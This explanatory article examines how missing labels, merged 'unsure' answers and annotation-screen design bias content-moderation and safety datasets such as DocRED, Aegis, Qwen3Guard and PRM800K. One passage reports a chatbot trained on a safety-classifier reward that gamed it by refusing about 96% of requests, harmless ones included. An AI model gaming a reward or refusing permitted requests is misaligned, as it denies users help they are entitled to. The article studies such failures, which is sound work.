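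Reading a missing label as "no" does not affect the 522 unsafe texts, since one true category is enough to make a text unsafe. The other 1,158 are certain to be safe only if somebody judged each of them in every category, and it is unclear from these descriptions whether anybody did. Reading a gap as "no" can make an unsafe text look safe, but not the reverse. If a classifier correctly flags an unsafe text that was recorded as safe, the test counts a false alarm, so any such errors favour permissive classifiers.

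*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when automated moderation should pass a case to a person, treats each combination of a text and a category as a separate test item instead of giving each text a single verdict. A researcher can then leave out a combination nobody judged and keep the text's other labels.

OpenAI checked its own training data for missing labels. Because accuracy is uninformative when nearly all texts are harmless, Markov and colleagues had auditors review, for each category, ten texts that had the label and ten that the current model gave a more than 50% probability of belonging in the category. The second group can reveal missing labels, but only among texts the model already scores above 50%.

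### How many labels go missing?

To find out whether unmarked content was recorded correctly, somebody has to label the same items again from scratch. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* for part of DocRED, a dataset for teaching software to extract relations between people, places and things from Wikipedia articles. An average DocRED article mentions about 20 such entities, which makes nearly 400 ordered pairs, each of which can have any of 96 relations. To save work, DocRED's creators had software suggest relations using a public database and a trained model. Annotators then removed wrong suggestions and added missing relations. Every pair left without a label counted as "no relation".

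Two experts checked every pair in 96 of the articles, at about half an hour per article.

| | Relations in the 96 articles |
|---|---|
| Suggested by software and kept by annotators | 1,167 |
| Added by annotators | 47 |
| Missing from DocRED but found by the experts | 2,094 |
| **Total** | **3,308** |

Of the 2,141 relations that the software had not suggested, annotators added 2%. (The paper's introduction gives the share they left out as 95.7%, but its counts give 97.8%.) If we treat a relation as a stand-in for a fault that an annotator should have marked, the counterpart of L is 63%. The experts sometimes disagreed at first, so some of the 3,308 are debatable. They also kept every relation already in DocRED, so this comparison cannot show how many of the existing labels were wrong.

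The gaps were content-dependent noise, because some relations were more likely to be missing than others. By the paper's counts, DocRED lacked 58% of the relations whose type is common in the public database and 68% of the others. The few relations that annotators added were mostly easy to find. More than 70% of them concerned something first mentioned in an article's first three sentences, while the missing relations were spread almost evenly through the articles.

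The missing labels also distorted the measurement of models. ATLOP, a model trained on DocRED, appeared to be wrong in 34% of the relations it reported in these articles, but measured against the experts' labels it was wrong in 10%. About seven in ten of its apparent false alarms were therefore real relations that nobody had marked. Its recall, the share of real relations that it found, fell from 59% to 30% with the experts' labels. The original labels had made the model appear to report too many relations, when it actually missed most of them.

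Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) repaired a much larger part of the dataset in *Revisiting DocRED*. They trained three newer models on some of the articles, used them to suggest relations in the rest, and asked people to check the suggestions. This raised the number of recorded relations in the 4,053 articles from 50,503 to 120,664. The repaired test articles have about 35 relations each, as many as the experts found from scratch, but the training articles have only 28. If the two groups of articles are alike, about a fifth of the relations in the training articles are still missing.

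Models trained and tested on the repaired data, Re-DocRED, scored about 13 points higher on F1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines recall with precision, the share of reported relations that are real. The gain combines the effects of better training labels and better test labels. Tan and colleagues' experiment on Re-TACRED, a carefully corrected dataset of single sentences, helps separate the two. They changed 30% of the relations to "no relation" in both the training and the test data.

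| Re-TACRED | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 90.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 30% of relations hidden | 65.6 | 71.7 | 68.5 |

If the hidden relations were a random selection, the original model would have kept its recall of 91.3 on the damaged test. Its precision would have dropped from 90.6 to 63.4, because 30% of its correct answers would have counted as mistakes. Its F1 would then be about 75, so roughly 16 of the 22 lost points come from the faulty test and six from worse training. But F1 understates the effect of the worse training, which lowered recall by about 20 points by teaching the model to report fewer relations.

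These results are from 2022, and today's software would suggest more of the relations that DocRED's annotators never saw. However, annotators added few relations because people tend not to add to a list that somebody else has started, and better suggestions would not necessarily change that.

### Why training code cannot always skip the blanks

Storing every blank as "not judged" and leaving it out of training, as Potato's three-label setting allows, can fail. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using image collections in which people had named one thing in each picture and left everything else unmentioned. If the training code ignores the unmentioned things, training has no examples of "no", and a model can get a perfect result by answering "yes" to everything.

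The usual solution is to assume that every unmarked label is a "no". For K possible labels, where fᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

−(1/K) × [sum of log fᵢ over marked labels + sum of log(1 − fᵢ) over unmarked labels]

Cole and colleagues call this the "assume negative" loss. Most of its assumed labels are correct. If a reply has two of 14 possible faults and the annotator ticks one, 12 of the 13 blanks really are "no". But if the model gives the overlooked fault a probability of 90%, the correct label would add 0.11 to the sum (before the division by K), while the assumed "no" adds 2.30. That is about 22 times as much, so the loss heavily penalizes the model for correctly predicting a fault the annotator missed.

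One remedy is to give less weight to blanks that are assumed to mean "no". With one ticked box and 13 blanks, Cole and colleagues would multiply each blank's penalty by 1/13, which reduces a penalty of 2.30 to 0.18. They also tried estimating the missing labels during training. On a collection with 20 possible labels per picture, this worked nearly as well as training on complete labels, although people had supplied only a twentieth of them.

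Explicit "no" labels reduce the need for such assumptions. DocRED has some, because its annotators rejected many of the software's suggestions. Huang and colleagues trained one model with only these rejected suggestions as examples of "no relation", and trained the same model again treating every unmarked pair as "no relation". The model trained on rejections found more of the uncommon relations, and the mix of relations it found was closer to the experts'. A check-all-that-apply screen that starts empty doesn't record which options people considered and rejected.

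## What happens when uncertain answers are merged into one class?

When training code accepts only two classes, a merge rule assigns answers such as "unsure", "neutral" or "hard to say" to one of them, so the dataset contains choices that the annotators did not make.

Suppose annotators judge 100 chatbot replies and label 60 acceptable, 10 bad and 30 unsure. All 70 definite labels are correct. Half of the unsure replies are actually bad, so the full set contains 25 bad replies and 75 acceptable ones.

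| What the developer does with the 30 unsure replies | Lenient errors | Harsh errors | Share of bad replies in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as acceptable | 15 of 25 (L = 60%) | None | 10% |
| Counts them as bad | None | 15 of 75 (H = 20%) | 40% |
| Drops them | None | None | 14% |

None of these options produces the true share of 25%. Both merges get 85 of the 100 labels right, so the developer can't use accuracy to choose between them.

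Dropping the unsure replies leaves only correct labels, but it skews the data because it removes 60% of the bad replies and only 20% of the acceptable ones. It also removes the replies that people found hardest to judge, so the data left for training a reward model contains open threats and harmless small talk but few veiled threats.

The developer could instead record each unsure reply as half bad. The data would then show 10 + 15 = 25 bad replies, which is correct, but only because exactly half of the unsure replies are bad. If 6 of the 30 were bad, the true total would be 16 and the data would still show 25. In general, if a share q of n unsure replies is bad,

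lenient errors from counting them as acceptable = q × n

harsh errors from counting them as bad = (1 − q) × n

The annotators' answers are not enough to estimate q. Someone has to judge some of the unsure replies again, with more time or better information.

### A harsh merge on purpose

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deliberately counted every "Unsure" answer as an injury when training a classifier. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier, which reads three sentences of a story and a machine-written fourth, and scores how likely the fourth is to introduce an injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic failures that the researchers ultimately wanted to prevent. Contractors answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether the new sentence contained an injury. If the votes on a text were evenly split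 and no staff member had labelled it, Redwood chose "Yes" over "Unsure" and "Unsure" over "No". This tie rule probably mattered little, since 89% of the training texts had only one label.

Redwood trained four versions of the classifier and tested them on about 100,000 new texts. Each missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries but rejected 24.5% to 27.8% of the harmless texts.

These false alarms had other causes besides the merge. Redwood also repeated the injurious training texts up to five times to bring their number closer to that of the harmless ones, which tends to raise a classifier's scores. Most importantly, the researchers rejected any text that scored more than about 0.2%. They had looked for the lowest threshold that would leave the stories about as good as before, as judged by people who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences.

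This way of choosing the threshold would probably have offset much of the effect of a different merge. If Redwood had counted "Unsure" as "no injury", doubtful texts would have scored lower, and the researchers could have lowered the threshold further before the stories got worse. The false alarm rate of about 25% therefore depends heavily on how much harmless text they could discard without hurting the stories. Ziegler and colleagues report no classifier trained with the opposite merge, so it is unknown how many of the false alarms the merge caused. They did try training methods that penalised missed injuries more than false alarms, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others. This suggests that a heavier penalty adds little when the threshold is already so low, although the researchers did not study this rigorously.

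The test labels had a different problem. The screen for the main test set had no "Unsure" button because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers. For consistency, Redwood then removed the button for a second test set, made up of texts that contractors had written to fool the classifiers. Labellers marked many borderline texts in this second set "Yes". This had roughly the same effect as the merge rule in training, since a classifier got the same penalty for accepting one of these texts as for accepting a stabbing.

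### Neutral steps in PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes PRM800K, a dataset for which people labelled each step of machine-written solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI released the dataset in 2023, with about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions. The researchers allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative.

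PRM800K handles unjudged steps in a similar way. For about 95% of the dataset, labelling stopped at the first wrong step, and the later steps received no label. Potato's first-error mode would have marked them all incorrect. Stopping early avoids marking sound steps incorrect by default, but it also changes the mix of labels, because a faulty solution contributes all its sound opening steps and only one wrong one. Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

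The meaning of "neutral" is less clear. In the main text, Lightman and colleagues say the label indicates ambiguity, for steps that are subtly misleading or technically valid but unhelpful. But their summary of the labelling instructions defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress towards the solution, such as "We need to find the largest common factor", which only restates a problem.

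The best merge depends on which of these definitions applies. If a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, counting it as negative is a harsh error whenever the label is supposed to show correctness, but if the step is subtly misleading, counting it as positive may be a lenient error. The instructions are probably the better guide to what labellers did, in which case most neutral labels do not mean that the labeller was in doubt. Labellers also had a separate flag for steps they did not know how to judge, and rarely used it.

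The process reward model trained on PRM800K predicts a probability for each of the three labels, and the merge comes afterwards. Suppose it gives a step a 60% chance of being positive, 35% of being neutral and 5% of being negative. The step scores 95% if neutral counts as positive and 60% if it counts as negative. To score a whole solution, the researchers either multiplied the scores of its steps or took the lowest one. With ten such steps, multiplication gives

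0.95¹⁰ = 60% or 0.60¹⁰ = 0.6%

The merge changes this solution's score by a factor of about 100. But it made almost no difference in OpenAI's test, where the reward model chose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

| | Step scores multiplied | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
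| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Counting neutral as positive led to four more solved problems out of 500 when scores were multiplied, and one fewer when the lowest score was used. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor and use the best combination, neutral as positive with multiplied scores, in the rest of their paper.

The test does not show that merging is harmless in general. The model had learned from all three labels, so we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had merged them before training. The test also uses the scores only to rank solutions to the same problem, so if a merge lowers them all by a similar factor, the same solution still ranks first. A developer who instead accepted every solution that scored over 50% would see a large difference, since the ten-step solution above would pass under one merge and fail under the other.

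The researchers also noticed that their large model was slightly biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the large model's probability for a negative label was above 20%.

### When annotators find toxicity hard to judge

Merge rules can also apply to individual votes, before anyone combines them into a label. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents 1.8 million reader comments, now known as the Civil Comments dataset. Annotators rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic".

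Borkan and colleagues do not explain how "Hard to Say" affects the result, but later descriptions of the dataset imply that it has the same effect as "Not Toxic". *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) defines a comment's score as the number of positive annotations divided by the number of annotators. The dataset card *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives 0.5 as the score at which a comment counts as toxic. An annotator who chooses either answer adds to the number of annotators but not to the number of positive annotations, so both answers lower the score by the same amount.

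Suppose ten people rate a comment. Four call it toxic, three find it hard to say and three call it not toxic.

| Treatment of "Hard to Say" | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as not toxic | 4/10 = 0.40 | Not toxic |
| Dropped | 4/7 = 0.57 | Toxic |
| Counts as half a toxic vote | 5.5/10 = 0.55 | Toxic |
| Counts as toxic | 7/10 = 0.70 | Toxic |

Most annotators with an opinion found the comment toxic, but the dataset's rule labels it acceptable. An even split is labeled toxic instead, because a comment that exactly half of the annotators call toxic meets the 0.5 threshold.

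This dataset labels 8% of the comments as toxic. The scores alone do not show how many more would be labeled toxic if "Hard to Say" votes were counted differently. If ten people rate a comment and its score is 0.4, the six who did not call it toxic may have chosen "Not Toxic", "Hard to Say" or any mixture of the two.

A numerical scale can give unsure answers their own value. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) uses −2 for very toxic, −1 for toxic, 0 for unsure and 1 for not toxic. The ten votes above would average −0.1, just on the toxic side of zero. But an average near zero can mean either that everyone was unsure or that people firmly disagreed.

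### Training by one rule and testing by another

NVIDIA's Aegis dataset labels text in a grey area "Needs Caution". *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) lists three classifiers that NVIDIA trained on the dataset. LlamaGuard-Permissive was trained to classify these texts as safe, while LlamaGuard-Defensive and a larger defensive model were trained to classify them as unsafe. In evaluation, however, these texts always counted as unsafe.

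This makes it hard to compare the permissive and defensive models fairly. If two classifiers perfectly reproduce their training labels for the 100 replies at the start of this section, the permissive one flags the 10 replies that annotators called bad, and the defensive one flags those 10 and the 30 that annotators were unsure about. The table gives their F1 scores.

| | Test counts unsure as bad | Test counts unsure as acceptable | Test uses the true labels |
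|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive classifier | 40 | 100 | 57 |
| Defensive classifier | 100 | 40 | 77 |

A test with merged labels favors a classifier that learned to merge answers the same way. Against the truth, the defensive classifier still has a higher F1 score, but by 20 points rather than 60, and both classifiers are 85% accurate.

*Aegis2.0* (2025), the second version of the dataset, changed the rule. It counts "Needs Caution" as safe in all its experiments and leaves the defensive alternative, counting the label as unsafe, to future work. Under its instructions, annotators use the label when they are unsure whether a text is toxic or lack the context to decide. If such a text is harmful, the merge turns the annotator's doubt into a lenient error.

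*Aegis2.0* also gives a different reason for having the "Needs Caution" label. More dark humour is acceptable in a chat assistant for gamers than in one for business users, so the right verdict depends on the product. An annotator may choose the label because they understand a dark joke but don't know which product it is for, or because they don't understand the joke. A single merge rule cannot suit both cases.

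### One model in two modes

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the most detailed comparison of two ways to merge an intermediate label. Its safety classifier labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or if applications might classify it differently. The classifier treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

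The controversial labels do not come directly from undecided people. Human annotators and synthetic data had supplied few examples, so the team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and texts on which they disagreed became controversial. To make a model stricter or looser, the team changed the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples. (The report is inconsistent about how. It first describes a model that became more permissive when the proportion of safe examples doubled, but then describes the strict models as the ones trained on extra safe examples.)

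The first observation is relevant to any merge rule, because merging also changes the ratio of acceptable to bad replies. In the 100-reply example, there are 9 acceptable replies for every bad one after a lenient merge, but only 1.5 after a harsh merge. A model may therefore become more or less permissive even on replies that nobody found doubtful.

The table shows F1 scores for the largest Qwen3Guard model on some of the English test sets. Prompts are users' requests, and responses are a chatbot's answers.

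| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set, prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis, prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest, responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |

Strict mode gains 15 points on Aegis and loses 14 on ToxicChat, although the model and its three-way labels are the same. The choice of mode usually matters less for responses. The Qwen team suspects that some test-set developers let doubtful requests through on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others block them at the start.

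Strict mode's lead is much smaller on Aegis 2.0 than on Aegis. One would expect this if "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe in Aegis and safe in Aegis 2.0, but the two test sets may differ in other ways.

The team's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. Someone deploying the classifier has to choose a mode without knowing which will score higher. Averaged over the same seven test sets, strict mode scores 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing classifier with only two labels. On English responses, strict mode alone averages 83.6, close to the 83.9 from choosing the better mode each time and well above the competitors.

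The mode that scores higher on one test can score lower on another. On Arabic prompts from the RTP-LX test set, the largest model scored 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode. In a different multilingual comparison, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that it scored 80.8 on Arabic in strict mode and 91.1 in loose mode.

To see what the third label contributed, the Qwen team also trained a mid-sized model without it. On ToxicChat this model scored 71.1, compared with 66.2 and 80.9 for the strict and loose modes of the three-label model. On Aegis it scored 86.1, compared with 90.9 and 75.3. The two-label model was in effect between strict and loose, closer to strict, but its users could not adjust this. On Aegis 2.0 it did slightly better than either mode, so the third label is not always an improvement.

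### When should doubt count against a response?

The usual argument for a harsh merge is that misses cost more than false alarms. Let M be the cost of accepting a bad item and F the cost of rejecting an acceptable one. If a share q of the unsure items is bad, rejecting them all is cheaper than accepting them all when

M / F > (1 − q) / q

If half of the unsure items are bad, labeling them all bad does less harm than labeling them all good whenever a miss is more harmful than a false alarm. If only 10% are bad, a miss has to be more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

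Redwood's case easily meets this condition. A missed injury counted as a catastrophe, while a false alarm did almost no harm because the story generator could write another sentence. The filter rejected half or more of the generator's proposed sentences, and people still found the stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

NVIDIA made a similar choice for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a filter that uses the defensive version of Aegis to check users' prompts. The user gets an error message instead of a video if the prompt falls into certain unsafe categories, such as violence, weapons and profanity, but "Needs Caution" is not on the list. The published rule would therefore let through a prompt that the classifier assigned to "Needs Caution" alone. In that case, NVIDIA would have counted doubtful text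 as "unsafe" when training the classifier but treated it as "safe" in the finished product.

False alarms do more harm in a chatbot, because its users came for an answer. *AEGIS* (2024), which presents NVIDIA's first version, calls over-defensiveness a big problem and warns that quick refusals make an assistant less helpful. It recommends caution rather than blocking for grey areas.

When the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a training reward, a small chatbot learned to refuse nearly every request. It earned a reward of 1 if the classifier judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 if either was unsafe or controversial. The share of requests it refused rose from 12.9% to 96.6% when it answered directly, and from 6.5% to 95.2% when it reasoned first. Of the 2,210 test requests, 2,000 were harmful and 210 were harmless. If the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the chatbot must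 have refused at least 135 of the harmless requests.

The harsh merge may have contributed to the refusals, but a more basic flaw was that the reward ignored helpfulness. The model could reliably earn it by refusing, and could have done so even if controversial answers had counted as safe. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to about 5–6%. The experiment did not vary the merge alone, so we can't tell from it how many refusals the merge caused.

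### Keeping the third answer

The cost argument supports rejecting doubtful content in some products, but developers do not have to record that content as bad. They can keep three labels in the data and apply the costs later, when a system has to accept or reject something. They can make either two-label version from a three-label file at any time, but they cannot recover the unsure answers from a file in which those answers have already been merged. This matters most for shared datasets, since a games company and a bank may want to merge the unsure answers into opposite classes.

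The *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, goes further by keeping the distribution of votes. Many people rated each conversation, and the dataset records how votes vary between demographic groups, which a Civil Comments score of 0.4 does not show. Researchers can therefore combine the votes in several ways and check whether their conclusions change. This approach costs more because each conversation needs many ratings.

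The usefulness of a third answer also depends on how it is defined. "Neutral" in PRM800K mostly seems to mean "correct but no progress", "Needs Caution" can mean that the annotator lacks context, and "controversial" in Qwen3Guard marks texts on which two models disagreed. A developer who pooled these labels as "unsure" would mix correct calculations with possible threats, and q would be very different for each group.

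Adding an "unsure" option can also change the other answers. When Smyth and colleagues added a neutral answer to their question about sports teams, it mostly drew students away from "no". Annotators asked "Does this reply contain a threat?" might respond similarly, with some who would have said "no" choosing "unsure" instead. A harsh merge would then label those replies as threats, although the same annotators would have recorded no threat on a yes/no screen. A lenient merge would return those replies to "no", so the added option would have affected only the time it took to answer.

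## Which way do errors lean in content moderation labels?

Several research teams have asked people to judge the same posts on differently designed screens. Their results show how much moderation labels depend on the screen's design, but the effect does not always go in the same direction.

### The same tweets on five screens

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) compared five layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each of 917 annotators in the United States to one layout. In every layout, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

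| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| One screen with "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

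The single screen produced the fewest flags, with about 11% fewer "offensive" labels and 13% fewer "hateful" labels than the average of the other four layouts. Pew's check-all lists lost about a quarter of the yes answers. But the single screen only partly tests the effect of blanks, because annotators who saw nothing wrong could click "neither". If an annotator ticked "hate speech" and moved on, the blank next to "offensive language" still counted as a "no".

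The instructions may have encouraged this. They defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", although they gave an example of a tweet that was both. With the two buttons side by side, annotators could easily treat them as alternatives.

Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have settled for ticking one label, or that seeing both labels together made them think too hard about the difference. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. The first explanation fits the missing "offensive" labels better than the missing "hateful" ones, because the hate speech button came first.

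In the last two layouts, annotators went through their tweets twice, once for each label, and applied each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

### What the models learned from each layout

The researchers then trained models on each layout's labels, using BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt to sort text into categories. They tested every model on labels pooled from all five layouts.

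| Training labels | Offensive: balanced accuracy | Offensive: ROC-AUC | Hateful: balanced accuracy | Hateful: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.690 | 0.806 |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.801 |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.696 | 0.794 |

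If we treat the test labels as true, balanced accuracy is

1 − (L + H) / 2

ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a flagged tweet a higher score than an unflagged one, so it does not depend on the score cutoff used to separate them.

The single-screen labels produced the worst model for offensive language on both measures. For hate speech, they produced the highest ROC-AUC but only the fourth-best balanced accuracy. Lenient training labels could cause this combination by producing a model that ranks tweets well but flags too few of them. However, the differences are small, and balanced accuracy treats L and H alike. Kern and colleagues do not report how many tweets each model flagged, so we can't tell whether the single-screen models were more lenient.

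### How earlier questions and tweets change the answer

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that also varied the layout of a hate speech task. According to slides about the project, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), the 1,007 annotators, who each labelled 20 tweets, saw the second question only after certain answers to the first.

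| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, choose the best category | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The first two columns are the figures that Kern and colleagues give for this experiment. The remainder assumes that each tweet ended up with at most one of the two labels. (Kern and colleagues describe the two orders as having opposite effects, but both labels were rarer when offensive language came first.)

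Motivated misreporting would predict this pattern. When the hate speech question came first, a "yes" finished the tweet and a "no" led to another question. Annotators said "yes" more often in that order. When the offensive language question came first, a "no" finished the tweet, and more tweets ended up with neither label. But this order required two yeses before a tweet counted as hate speech. An annotator who thought a slur was hateful rather than merely offensive might have said "no" to the first question and never reached the second. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

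The order of the tweets also affected the labels. Annotators called a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Beck calls this initial evidence of a contrast effect, in which people judge an item by how it differs from what they have just seen.

Moderators who spend the day reading extreme posts could become lenient towards moderately abusive ones because of a contrast effect. Epping and colleagues' blood cell experiment suggests an influence in the other direction, since people flagged more cells when they expected cancer to be common. In a queue full of severe abuse, the posts are extreme and abuse is common, so the overall effect on a borderline post is hard to predict.

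### Asking for facts or for a verdict

In some designs, the labels lean harsh. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. The forum, for example, prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

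One group of annotators said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers recorded a violation if an annotator said any of them was present. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified the decision. For each rule, both groups provided 20 labels for each of 2,000 images or comments.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but the factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

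Occasional mistaken yeses could explain part of this, since they add up across features as they do across the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. With three features and an independent 5% chance of a mistake on each, 14% of harmless items would count as violations. But people also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when judging violations, so being asked for a verdict seems to have made them less willing to say a feature was present.

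Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It remained when they told the factual group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after the features, or whether the question was about compliance or violation.

They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm somebody. Calling a skirt "short" only describes it, while saying that its wearer broke the dress code is an accusation. In the cost formula for merge rules, annotators may give more weight to false alarms when they judge violations.

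The researchers also trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against direct verdicts. Models trained on factual labels raised more false alarms in all four settings. On average, training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% label noise to the training data.

The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. The two groups gave significantly different labels to only 3.5% of the comments, compared with 37.8% of the meals, and the results for models trained on comments varied considerably. The researchers also chose items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of posts.

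### One question or two for a language model

The labels that language models assign also depend on how a question is divided. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 German TikTok comments related to immigration. When they asked in a single question whether a comment was anti-immigrant, the model flagged 30.2%. When they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, and required a yes to both, the model flagged 21.8%.

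On 1,200 comments that several people had labelled, the single-question labels matched the human majority 77.3% of the time, and the two-question labels matched it 84.4% of the time. Almost all of the difference came from the two-question labels having fewer false alarms.

Hakimi and colleagues note that the 21.8% is close to the human rate of 21.7%, but these figures cover different sets of comments. For a comparison on the same comments, we can use the 5,000 that both people and GPT-5.2 labelled. People flagged 22.8% of them. If we treat the human labels as true, the numbers of errors follow from two equations:

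harsh errors − lenient errors = model's flag rate − human flag rate

harsh errors + lenient errors = 100% − agreement

| | Flagged | Agreement with people | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 40.0% | 76.0% | 15% | 27% |
| Two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% | 27% | 15% |

Splitting the question removed almost half of the harsh errors but increased the lenient ones by more than three quarters.

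This sample makes the single question look harsher than it was, because the researchers deliberately filled 40% of the sample with comments that the question flagged, compared with 30.2% of the whole collection. After adjusting for this, L is about 21% and H is about 19% for the single question. It would still flag many more comments than people would (30% compared with about 19%), but mainly because acceptable comments are much more common than hostile ones.

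Besides asking fewer questions, the single-question prompt used a broader definition that included opposition to immigration policies. It also told the model to label ambiguous comments "not anti-immigrant", but this lenient default did not prevent the extra flags. The human annotators had used the two-question format, which may have favoured the model's two-question labels.

Splitting the question does not guarantee fewer flags either. Qwen3.5, another language model, flagged 30.6% of the whole collection when it answered the same two questions. An independent expert relabelled 120 comments and disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29. In 26 of these, Qwen3.5 had flagged a comment the expert considered acceptable.

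The errors also depended on the subject. For comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's flag rate was 28.7 points above the human rate with one question and 0.7 points above it with two. Anger about benefits often appears alongside words about immigration, and the single question seems to have led the model to treat this combination as hostility towards immigrants.

The difference partly carried over to smaller classifiers trained on these labels. Classifiers trained on the full set of single-question labels made 2.8 to 3.7 false alarms for every miss, compared with 1.9 to 2.4 for those trained on two-question labels and 1.9 to 2.7 for those trained on human labels.

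### Why splitting a question can raise or lower flags

The effect of splitting a question depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose 70% of annotators would say yes to each of two questions about a borderline comment, and the two answers are independent.

- If a flag requires both yeses, 0.7² = 49% of annotators flag the comment.
- If either yes is enough, 1 − 0.3² = 91% flag it.

Hakimi and colleagues required both answers to flag a comment, so an extra question gave the model another chance to clear it. Balagopalan and colleagues required only one of three features, so each question gave annotators another chance to find a violation.

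Kern and colleagues kept separate labels for hate speech and offensive language instead of combining the answers. When they split the screen, annotators decided on each label separately, and flags became more common, much as they do when a forced-choice format replaces a check-all list.

### Posts that nobody reported

User reports are another source of moderation labels. A developer who trains a classifier on them might label reported posts as bad and all other posts as acceptable by default.

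A missing report is as ambiguous as a blank box. Readers may have seen nothing wrong with the post, they may have disliked it but not bothered to report it, or the post may have reached only people who agreed with it. Abuse in a private group of like-minded users could go unreported more often than the same words in a public argument, which would make the noise content-dependent. People may also report opinions they dislike that break no rule, which can produce harsh errors.

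Checking the reported posts reveals only the second kind of mistake. Suppose users report 600 of 100,000 posts, and moderators confirm that 400 of them are bad. Two thirds of the reports are correct, but this says nothing about the posts that nobody reported. If moderators then check a random sample of 1,000 unreported posts and find 20 bad ones, about 1,990 of the 99,400 unreported posts are probably bad. L is then

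1,990 / (1,990 + 400) = 83%

although 98% of the unreported posts really are acceptable.

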